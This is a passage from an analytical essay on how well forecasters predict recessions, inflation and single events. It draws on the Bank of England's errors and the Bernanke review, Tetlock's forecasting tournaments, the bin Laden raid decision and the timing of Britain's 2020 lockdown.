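*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts with outcomes in 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%). The private forecasts are averages from Consensus Forecasts, a regular survey of professional economists, and the official forecasts are from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The average error in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between growth in recession years and the private forecast.

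| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, private | Recessions forecast, IMF | Average error, private | False alarms, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | −5.85 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | −4.82 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 81 | −2.01 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 113 | −0.41 | 33 |

In April of the year before each recession, private forecasters expected output to fall in only 5 of the 153 cases. By October of that year they had lowered their forecasts in 134 cases, but not by nearly enough. In October of the recession year itself, they still missed 35 of the recessions.

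Governments could not have avoided these misses by choosing between private and IMF forecasts, because the correlation between their errors was above 0.9. Among forecasts made in October for the following year, the private ones were more accurate in 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14.

Other counts look similar. Ahir and Loungani (2014), in *There will be growth in the spring*, found that private forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before. They predicted eight for 2010, of which three happened. Bloomberg's *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019) reports a count by Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting, in which the IMF had predicted four of 469 downturns since 1988 by the spring of the year before.

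### What a missed recession proves

Suppose growth follows a normal curve with an average of 3% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and nobody can tell in advance which years will be bad. The best single forecast is then 3% every year. Growth will be negative in about 12% of years, and a forecaster who predicts 3% will miss all of these recessions, by 4.2 points on average. If she published the whole curve instead, her probabilities would be exactly right. The actual shortfall of 5.85 points is larger, but much of it comes from selecting the bad years after the fact.

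An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack information, may fear for their reputations if they raise a false alarm, or may be slow to accept bad news. They found that forecasters also underestimated booms, and they take this as some evidence for a lack of information, since fear of wrongly predicting a recession would not explain a missed boom. The evidence is weak because a good central forecast varies less than the outcomes do, so it will be too low in the best years and too high in the worst ones whatever the forecasters' motives.

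The revisions are better evidence of a fault. When private forecasters cut a growth forecast by one percentage point between October and April, they tended to cut it by about another 0.35 points by the following October. If they had fully used the news available in April, their later revisions would not have been predictable. The pattern was weaker in recession years, and An and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero.

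The pandemic recession shows that people can expect an outcome without foreseeing its cause. In early 2019, according to Bloomberg, 42% of the members of an American association of business economists expected a recession to begin in the United States in 2020. A recession did begin that year, but it was caused by a virus that nobody had identified when the economists gave their forecasts. A firm that had prepared for an ordinary recession would not have been ready for governments to close its shops.

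### Structural breaks

Making the same forecasting error year after year is a different failure from missing the start of a recession. The Oxford econometrician David Hendry attributes the repeated errors to structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the relations or averages that a model was fitted to. He argues that a shift in an average harms forecasts most. Many other faults, such as an omitted variable, make forecasts less precise but not persistently too high or too low.

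Suppose a country's growth has averaged 2% for forty years. An economist's model assumes that growth moves halfway back to that average each year, so after a year of 1% it forecasts 1.5%. Then average growth falls to 0% and stays there. For simplicity, growth equals its average every year. A naive forecaster predicts that next year will be like this year.

| Year | Actual growth | Model's forecast | Naive forecast |
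|---|---|---|---|
| Last year before the break | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| First year after | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Second year after | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Third year after | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The naive forecaster is right again after one bad year. The model's forecast for the next year is one percentage point too high every year, because it treats a lasting fall in growth as a temporary dip. Its forecasts for two and three years ahead are even worse, at 1.5% and 1.75%. Recalculating the average helps only slowly, since after five years of zero growth the 45-year average is still 1.78%.

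If chance typically moves growth by one point a year, the naive forecaster's typical error is about 15% larger than the model's while average growth is stable, but about 18% smaller from the second year after the break. Which method is better depends on how often breaks occur. Neither predicts the first bad year, so Hendry's account explains why forecasts recover slowly from a surprise better than it explains why private forecasters failed to forecast 148 recessions in April of the year before.

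The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how, in the 2010s, the Bank persistently overestimated the trend in British productivity and expected faster wage growth than workers got.

Hendry and his colleague Grayham Mizon especially criticised dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead using probabilities for future shocks. The Oxford Martin School (2014) summarises their conclusion that these models fail just when central banks most need them, because their theory assumes that unanticipated changes will not affect how people make decisions. A reply on the economics blog longandvariable objects that the criticism applies to models with fixed parameters, and that economists also have models whose parameters change over time. The reply is correct, but the modeller still has to decide how often and how far the parameters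 change. With only a few past breaks to learn from, the modeller is in much the same position as the forecaster who did not know how often the woman swapped her coins.

### The Lucas critique

A government can also cause a break by acting on a model. Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation matches what workers expected, and falls by half a point for every point that inflation exceeds their expectations. For decades workers expect 2%, so whenever inflation reaches 4%, unemployment is 5%. A statistician who studies only inflation and unemployment will conclude that a government can have 5% unemployment if it accepts 4% inflation. The government then aims for 4% inflation every year. Workers soon expect 4%, and unemployment returns to 6%. The statistician's equation fitted every past year perfectly, but it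 failed because workers changed their expectations in response to the policy based on it.

Lucas wanted economists to keep using probabilities, but to model how people form expectations and make plans so that they could work out how behaviour would change under a new policy. This is a large part of why central banks adopted DSGE models. But the remedy works only if the model describes expectations correctly. According to the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, the Bank seriously underestimated the inflation that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, probably because it relied too much on "anchored expectations", the idea that people will go on believing that inflation will return to the target. That assumption may have described people's behaviour fairly well when inflation was near 2%, but poorly once it had passed 10%.

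### The Bank of England's errors

In August 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4% at the end of the year and then fall gradually towards 2%. Inflation instead averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. When the Bank's staff later put actual energy prices into a current version of their model, the error fell by about half. The Bank had taken its assumption for gas prices from financial markets, and by the third quarter of 2022 gas cost more than four times as much as assumed. Staff attribute most of the remaining error to the prices of other countries' exports, but about two points of that depends on their estimate that foreign prices affected Britain more strongly than usual.

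In *Central reservations* (2026), Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, calls it "a strange definition of failure" to judge a forecast by information that nobody had at the time. He compares this to marking this week's homework with last week's answer key. This is a fair defence of the Bank of England's economists, but a household deciding whether to fix its mortgage rate needed a forecast that allowed for higher gas prices. The defence also doesn't cover the errors that followed. Forecasts made since mid-2021 of inflation two years ahead have been almost two percentage points too low on average, and energy prices explain little of this.

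In August and November 2022, the Bank also forecast a prolonged recession that did not come. The August forecast assumed that energy prices would stay very high, but they fell, even faster than markets had expected in November. The government also limited household energy bills. The Bank's staff now also think that expensive energy reduces output by less than their earlier models implied.

Simpler methods would not have done much better. The Bank compared its forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with several alternatives, using only data available at the time. One was an autoregression, which predicts a variable only from its own recent values. The table gives each alternative's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) divided by the Bank's, so a number above 1 means the Bank did better.

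| Forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, autoregression | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, outside forecasters | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Growth, autoregression | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment, autoregression | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Bank's models, staff and committee together forecast inflation and growth two or three years ahead no better than an equation with almost no economics in it. The Bank did worse than that equation on unemployment one year ahead, partly because the government kept changing the end date of its pandemic scheme to pay furloughed workers' wages. The Bank's main DSGE model, COMPASS, was about as accurate as the published forecasts for inflation a year ahead. But the Bank tested a version it adopted only in 2025, after economists had improved its treatment of energy with the crisis in mind. *Forecasting for monetary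 policy* (2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite large recent errors.

### Bands around the forecast

For many years the Bank presented its forecasts in fan charts, whose shaded bands around the central forecast showed how likely inflation or growth was to fall within each range. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) judge in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* that the fans were relatively well calibrated for inflation but less so for growth.

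How well a forecast band performs depends heavily on which years' errors it is based on. The Bank's typical error for inflation one year ahead was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. A 90% band based only on the earlier errors would have extended about one point either side of the forecast. If the later errors followed a normal curve with the average and spread that the Bank reports, only about one outcome in five would have fallen inside that band. A band based on the whole decade would extend about four points either side, so a forecast of 2% would come with a range from −2% to 6%. That range would have been too wide to be of much use to businesses in 2017. It would have reflected the uncertainty much better in 2021, though it would still have excluded the 2022 peak.

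The fan charts combined past forecast errors with the committee's judgement. They were hard to evaluate because a reader could not tell whether a wide band reflected large past errors or the committee's worries.

### Bernanke's review

In July 2023, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to examine how it made and used forecasts. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the accuracy of other major central banks had deteriorated to a similar extent since the pandemic. He made twelve recommendations, which Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data* reprints. The main ones were that the Bank should:

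- replace COMPASS or thoroughly revise it, with better models of wages, energy and finance, and without assuming that long-term inflation expectations always stay anchored
- stop relying on small adjustments to the previous forecast, which can hide a change in the economy, and have staff report large errors and their causes
- give the central forecast less emphasis and publish alternative scenarios beside it
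- abolish the fan charts, because they had "weak conceptual foundations", added little information and attracted little public attention.

Most of these criticisms concern how the Bank made its forecasts, and they do not imply that probabilities for inflation cannot exist. Bernanke's recommendation to replace fan charts with more qualitative descriptions of risk is harder to defend, because a reader can check afterwards whether 90% of outcomes fell inside a 90% band but cannot check a phrase such as "risks are tilted upwards" in the same way.

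Aikman, Bidder and colleagues tested quantile regressions, which estimate how the best and worst outcomes, as well as the average, depend on current conditions. These outperformed the fan charts in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. The researchers add that such methods are only as good as the past data they use.

### Scenarios in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have since moved further towards scenarios. In April 2025, just after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* replaced its usual baseline with a "reference forecast" that assumed the policies announced by 4 April. The Bank of England used to call its central forecast the committee's best collective judgement, but now describes it as a reasonable baseline. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) attributes such changes to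 larger shocks and structural change.

In April 2026, the Bank published three scenarios instead of a central forecast. Reuters (2026) reported that the Bank did so because of uncertainty over the Iran war. In Scenario A, the mildest, oil and gas prices followed the markets and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year. In Scenario B, the rise in energy prices was more persistent. In Scenario C, it was severe, and workers and firms responded more strongly by raising wages and prices.

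Taylor says that "radical uncertainty prevailed" when the Bank made this choice, but also that the staff set energy prices in Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile of outcomes implied by oil and gas option prices. The Bank had therefore used a probability distribution and left most of it out of the headline. Option prices are an imperfect source because, like the Lloyd's rates that Keynes discussed, they also reflect what people will pay for protection. Still, they gave the Bank some basis for calling C unlikely. Taylor also used the Bank's standard assumptions to draw the central forecast it had not published, which lay between A and B.

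He prefers to keep both scenarios and probabilities. He thinks the uncertainty remains even if the Bank removes the fan chart, and he suggests giving the public some guidance on how likely the scenarios are. He also points out that three possible energy shocks and three possible responses of wages and prices make nine combinations. The Bank published three and changed both factors together in them, so readers could not tell how much each one mattered.

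Other central banks have made different choices. According to Taylor, the European Central Bank keeps a library of scenarios ready for use. Sweden's Riksbank publishes its expected path for interest rates with a range around it, and the Federal Reserve publishes the path each of its policymakers prefers.

Scenarios are useful for checking whether a policy would survive a bad outcome, but their calibration cannot be checked if they have no probabilities. If inflation follows none of the three paths, nobody can say whether the Bank misjudged the risks.

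### Two readings of the misses

Critics take the misses to show that the future of an economy has no usable probabilities. Private and official forecasters miss the same recessions, and elaborate models forecast inflation two years ahead no better than a simple equation does, which suggests that the information does not exist in advance. The other interpretation is that usable probabilities exist, but the forecasts and bands were badly made. Forecasters revise too slowly, and the Bank has overestimated unemployment on average since 2015, a bias it could have noticed and corrected.

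The count of missed recessions does not show which of these readings is right. A forecaster assessing the 1,306 cases in the study by An and colleagues in advance might have given 200 of them a 40% chance of recession and the other 1,106 a 7% chance. If 80 recessions followed in the first group and 73 in the second, her probabilities would have been well calibrated and very useful to a finance ministry. But she would never have put the chance of a recession above 50%, so a study that counted only yes-or-no predictions would record all 153 recessions as missed.

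To decide between the readings, researchers need to check how well calibrated forecasters' advance probabilities were for many countries and several crises. They could also choose a method for drawing bands using only data up to 2007, then test it on 2009, 2020 and 2022. If about 90% of outcomes fell inside the method's 90% bands, and the bands were narrow enough to affect decisions, the earlier bands were badly made. If every method that looked good before a break failed after it, the critics would have a much stronger case.

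Even a large study would contain few independent tests. Forty of the 153 recessions happened in 2009, largely because of one financial crisis, so they provide little more evidence of a forecaster's skill than a handful of separate recessions would. On the evidence so far, the second reading is more convincing for inflation up to a year ahead, where the Bank's forecasts beat the simple equation and its fan charts were fairly reliable. The reading is much weaker for forecasts three years ahead, and the directors of the $100 million plant need to know about demand over twenty years.

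## The record of people who put numbers on single events

Economic forecasters mostly publish single numbers for growth or inflation, so it is hard to judge how well they would have estimated probabilities. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have spent decades asking people for probabilities instead, on questions such as whether a president will lose power or a country will test a nuclear bomb. The best forecasters' probabilities are quite informative when the answer is only a few months away. There is much less evidence about forecasts for many years ahead.

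### Scoring a forecast

Tetlock's later studies use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one director gives a 90% chance that a rival will announce a new plant this year, and another gives 60%. If the rival does, the first scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the second scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.36. Anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

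Forecasters have no reason to exaggerate under the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect to score 0.21 if she says so and 0.25 if she says 90%. The score also distinguishes between forecasters who are equally well calibrated. The firm's planner gave ten events probabilities of 80% or 20%, and a colleague gave them all 50%. Both were perfectly calibrated, but the planner's average score was 0.16 and the colleague's was 0.25.

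### Tetlock's experts

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as wars between states and the growth of emerging markets. The project ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

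Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts in Tetlock's study were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. People forecasting outside their own field did no worse than the specialists. Critics of probability can fairly cite these results, but the experts had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there was no public contest to win. They also had no training in probability and no quick feedback. The study is therefore better evidence of how experts usually forecast than of how well people can forecast.

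### The tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid for a series of forecasting tournaments between university teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, who could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first two years had 199 questions, open for 102 days on average. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Over all four years, the project gathered more than a million forecasts on over 500 events.

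The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions, so they could tell what helped. Less than an hour of training on reference classes and common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in teams added roughly another 10%. Each year, the researchers also put the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own. If the superforecasters had merely been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they didn't, two years in a row.

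The project's best method gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. It beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other university teams by 40%. After the second year, IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

A more famous claim, that superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information, is doubtful. It appears in *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a paper from the company that grew out of the project. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a forum post by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), traces the figure to a study that had no group made up only of superforecasters. The study compared the project's best method, chosen after the results were known, with a market in which analysts traded on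 the outcomes. The project's own prediction market did only about as well as the analysts' market, so much of the gap may have come from how the forecasts were combined.

The argument about single events, however, depends more on calibration than on who won. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) measured calibration in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, which covered three years, 344 questions and almost 500,000 forecasts. Forecasters were on average 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Confidence matched accuracy closely over most of the range and least well at the top, where forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time and those made with complete certainty came true 84% of the time. Training and teamwork together cut the average overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to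 0.7.

### Rounding the numbers off

Good calibration doesn't show that forecasters need exact percentages, since "likely" and "unlikely" might do just as well. Governments often prefer words. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

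In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when expressed in such language. They rounded 888,328 of the project's forecasts, on 380 questions, each to the middle of a broad category. With two categories, every forecast above 50% became 75%, so a 95% forecast of an event that happened scored 0.0625 instead of 0.0025. The table shows how much the rounding worsened the Brier score on the median question.

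| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Trained, in teams | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |
| Everyone | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The percentages for superforecasters are large partly because their scores were close to zero before rounding. But rounding would not have made forecasts consistently worse if the finer distinctions had been arbitrary. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from an intelligence textbook about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven categories, enough to separate the two. For untrained people working alone, rounding to seven categories lost practically no accuracy, so the case for exact percentages is much weaker for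 them. Education and skill with numbers did not predict who could make finer distinctions, once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy.

### The class that the forecaster supplies

If about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance have happened, a government can rely on her next 70% forecast much as an insurer relies on its record of claims. Mises held that a numerical probability for a single election could only be a metaphor, because the election belongs to no class, but the forecaster's earlier 70% forecasts do form a class.

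A follower of Mises could reply that this frequency describes the forecaster and not the event. This is partly right. Of two well-calibrated people, one can give a coup a 40% probability and the other 80% because one of them knows more, so neither number is the coup's own probability. But a government can still compare their Brier scores and use the result when deciding whether to evacuate its embassy. The record refutes the claim that numbers for single events never have an adequate basis, but it leaves open Keynes's narrower claim that some of them have none.

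### Short horizons and ready-made questions

IARPA needed questions that it could settle clearly, generally within a year. Forecasters didn't have to work out what to ask, and most questions had yes or no answers. The tournaments therefore tested whether people can assign good probabilities to possibilities they are given, but hardly tested whether they can identify the possibilities themselves. The directors of the $100 million plant failed to do this when they overlooked the toxic chemical.

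Forecasts made further ahead were also less accurate, even over a few months. The next table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions open for at least a month. The scores are half those reported by Mellers and colleagues, who use a scale twice as large.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
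| Trained, in teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone scored little better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions. Some questions had more than two possible outcomes and were harder to guess, so these people knew slightly more than the comparison suggests. Superforecasters did much better, but their error was more than three times as large in the first week as in the last.

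Precise numbers were valuable beyond the easiest, most immediate forecasts. Friedman and colleagues separated out the near-certain forecasts made in the last two weeks of each question, divided the rest into three groups by time horizon, and found generally similar results in each. But the average forecast looked only 76 days ahead, and they say their data can't show what happens over several years.

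Longer records are rare because researchers have to wait so long for them. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and three colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change, so some knowledge is evidently useful over decades. However, the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and demand for the plant's product may change faster.

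AI systems can make far more forecasts than people, but they have to wait just as long for the outcomes. Testing them on past events is risky because their training data may contain the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, therefore runs a test called ForecastBench on questions that are still open. In October 2025, it reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, where lower is better, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. It extrapolated that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If AI systems overtake the best people on such questions, that will be further evidence that public information supports useful probabilities, though it won't show how far ahead those probabilities remain useful.

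### The Bolivian election

Kay and King mention Tetlock's work only briefly in *Radical Uncertainty*. By Chivers's account, they object that it deals with well-defined events, such as the result of the 2020 Bolivian presidential election, and so leaves no room for something completely different. They think "I don't know" is the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis within ten years.

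Chivers looked up the Good Judgment forecast for Bolivia in February 2020. It gave Luis Arce 31%, Jeanine Áñez 27%, Carlos Mesa 23%, Luis Camacho 16%, and "someone else or another outcome" 3%. He argued that the last entry allows for unforeseen outcomes, and that whether 3% was enough is an empirical question.

Arce won with about 55% of the vote. His win was the most likely outcome on the list, but one result is little evidence for or against a forecast of 31%. The pandemic delayed the vote from May to October, and Áñez withdrew in September. Few people had foreseen any of this in February, but the list of possible winners still included Arce. The forecast would have been less useful to a company that had planned to sign a contract with a new government in the summer, because its decision depended on the date as well as the winner.

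Chivers is right that a forecast can include an entry for the unforeseen, and researchers can check whether entries of 3% come true about 3% of the time. This works well for a bettor who backs Arce and would lose the same stake under any other outcome. Kay and King's objection is stronger when the loss depends on which other outcome occurs, as it did for the plant.

To estimate the chance of a financial crisis, Chivers starts from a base rate. He counts two global crises in the past century, depending on the definition, which gives about 20% per decade, and he would then adjust this for current conditions. This is a reasonable start and more useful than "I don't know", but the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two events. If crises occur at random at a constant rate, two in a century is compatible with anything from about 2% to 50% per decade. Chivers also says that the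 method works whatever the size of the question. The tournaments are little evidence for this, because their questions rarely ran for more than a year.

He has better evidence for his complaint about vague words. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which people put numbers on such phrases. The middle half of the answers for "possible" spanned up to 43 percentage points. If forecasters write "likely" instead of 75%, as Kay and King may want, readers will understand less and won't be able to tell afterwards whether the forecaster was wrong.

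### Very rare events

A superforecaster's success on hundreds of ordinary questions does not show that we can trust her estimate of a one-in-a-thousand disaster. IARPA deliberately avoided asking about events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Forecasters still gave many extreme probabilities, often because a question was about to close. But judging that a president will probably survive the last week before a question closes takes a different skill from estimating the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

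Ordinary forecasters also did worst on their extreme forecasts. When they were completely certain, they were wrong 16% of the time. When Friedman and colleagues rounded ordinary forecasters' probabilities below about 14% or above 86%, accuracy on the median question slightly improved, so the finer distinctions there were of doubtful value. The same rounding sharply reduced superforecasters' accuracy. Friedman, whom the US Holocaust Memorial Museum consulted, noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But the lowest category in his study includes both 1% and 14%, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell one chance in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand.

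Two forecasters who give those last two probabilities will almost always have nearly identical Brier scores, because the event usually doesn't happen. It would take a very large number of comparable cases to tell which forecaster is closer to the true probability, and an unprecedented disaster has none.

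## Three policy decisions examined

Presidents, ministers and pension trustees have to act on their judgements, unlike tournament forecasters. Critics and defenders of probability models have drawn opposite lessons from the American raid on Osama bin Laden in 2011 and from Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown in 2020. Kay and King also criticise the valuation of a British university pension scheme, where a small change in one assumption can turn a shortfall of billions into a surplus.

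### The raid on Osama bin Laden

In spring 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send US Navy SEALs to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where bin Laden might be living. The leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95%. Most advisers said about 80%, the senior CIA official Michael Morell said 60%, and a few said 40% or 30%. Morell was cautious because he had taken part in the debate over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist. Kay explains in *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract from his book with King, that after the failures over Iraq, American agencies expected analysts to express their confidence in numbers.

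Obama told the meeting that the chance of finding bin Laden was "50-50" and "a flip of the coin". He ordered the raid, and the SEALs found and killed bin Laden. Obama later complained that his advisers had given him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

Suppose, for illustration, that finding bin Laden is worth 100, raiding the wrong house is worth −60, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that he is in the house, the expected utility of the raid is 100p − 60(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 60/160, or 37.5%. For a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold is L/(G + L). If raiding the wrong house is instead worth −200, because soldiers might die and Pakistan might break off relations, the threshold rises to 67%.

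| Probability that bin Laden is there | Value of raid if the wrong house costs 60 | Value of raid if the wrong house costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −12 | −110 |
| 50% | +20 | −50 |
| 69% | +50 | +7 |
| 80% | +68 | +40 |
| 95% | +92 | +85 |

If the loss is 60, only the advisers who said 30% should oppose the raid. The others need to settle whether the chance is 50% or 80% if the loss is 200, but not if it is 60. The estimates also left out the chance that the raid would fail even with bin Laden at home, as an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran had failed in 1980. If that chance were 20% and the loss from such a failure were 60, the lower threshold would rise from 37.5% to 47%.

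The defenders' case comes from Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. They imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who doesn't know which urn they are drawing from has a 60% chance of drawing a red marble, so two equally plausible estimates can be averaged into one. Averaging estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% gives 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser think that Obama gave too much weight to the low estimates when he settled on 50%. They would discount the lowest, which came from a "Red Team" told to be sceptical. Without it, the average is 78%.

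The averages are less objective than Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest. The 69% counts each figure once, although most of the advisers said about 80%. Treating the figures as equally plausible is also a version of the rule of equal probabilities, which led the plant's directors to different answers depending on how they divided the outcomes. But most reasonable ways of combining the estimates give between 65% and 80%, which is much more informative than a range of 30% to 95%.

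Kay and King reject the claim that Obama meant a probability of 0.5. They think he was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. They are probably right about what he meant, but he also didn't know whether bin Laden was in any other walled house in Pakistan, and he ordered a raid only on this one. He must have thought bin Laden was far more likely to be in this house than in any of the others, and likely enough to justify the danger.

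Chivers suggests starting from a base rate. Pakistan has about 32 million households, so a house picked at random would have a 1 in 32 million chance of being bin Laden's. This is logically sound but of little practical help. Getting from there to 70% would take evidence about 75 million times more likely if bin Laden lived in the house than if he didn't, and nobody could work out such a figure from a courier's phone call. A better reference class would be earlier leads that the CIA had considered equally strong.

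The advisers' uncertainty did affect whether Obama should wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts state how far their estimate might move if they had another month. Suppose the current estimate is 70%, and raiding the right house is worth 100 and the wrong house −200, so an immediate raid is worth 10 on average. If the analysts are equally likely to say 60%, 70% or 80% a month later, waiting is worth about 17, because Obama would call off the raid at 60%. If they instead have a 35% chance of confirming that bin Laden is there and a 15% chance of confirming that he isn't, and otherwise stay at 70%, waiting is worth 40. Obama would have to weigh the gain from waiting against the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and leave. The best decision can therefore differ between two cases with the same 70% estimate, so Keynes's idea of weight has a practical use within a probability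 model.

### Britain's first lockdown

On 16 March 2020, the British government advised people to keep their distance from others, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. Much of the scientific advice came from a committee called SAGE. One of its most important figures was the doubling time, the number of days infections take to double.

| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks | Time to grow a hundredfold |
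|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 25 times | 20 days |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 11 times | 27 days |
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 5.0 times | 40 days |

According to the blog julesandjames (2023), SAGE's scientists were assuming a doubling time of about five or six days. The blog quotes evidence that Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, gave to a parliamentary committee that July. He said the advice changed when the scientists saw infections doubling every three days instead of every six or seven. Neil Ferguson led the team at Imperial College London whose report of 16 March called for much stricter measures. In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he puts the true doubling time between 3.7 and 4.2 days, which he says was within the range his report explored.

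The scientists also started from too low an estimate of cases. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) he thought people could not imagine how fast the numbers would grow from those reported by 12 March, which were 590 cases and ten deaths in Britain. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. If it was four times higher and doubled every four days, the epidemic was eight days further on than it had seemed.

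Ferguson's evidence suggests that the way officials used the numbers also caused delay. His team published an estimate of the death rate among infected people on 11 February, but SAGE's modelling group wanted similar estimates from several teams and did not report any until March. SAGE then adopted the Imperial estimate as its "reasonable worst case", a label that made it sound unlikely. Ferguson adds that nobody formally compared the harm from overreacting with the harm from underreacting, and that ministers had not told SAGE what they were trying to achieve.

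The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its conclusions in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response as "too little, too late" and concludes that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. According to modelling it cites, this would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not claim that the death toll for the whole pandemic would have been lower.

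The Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, criticised the Inquiry's statement that modelling had "established" the reduction. It had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 is not the effect of the lockdown's date alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definite but said the finding on timing rested on all the evidence. He added that the academic paper behind the figure had not made clear that it allowed for the voluntary measures.

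An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) rejects the estimate altogether, citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by little more than 3%. But an average across many places does not show how many more people died because of a week's delay in one country where infections were doubling every four days.

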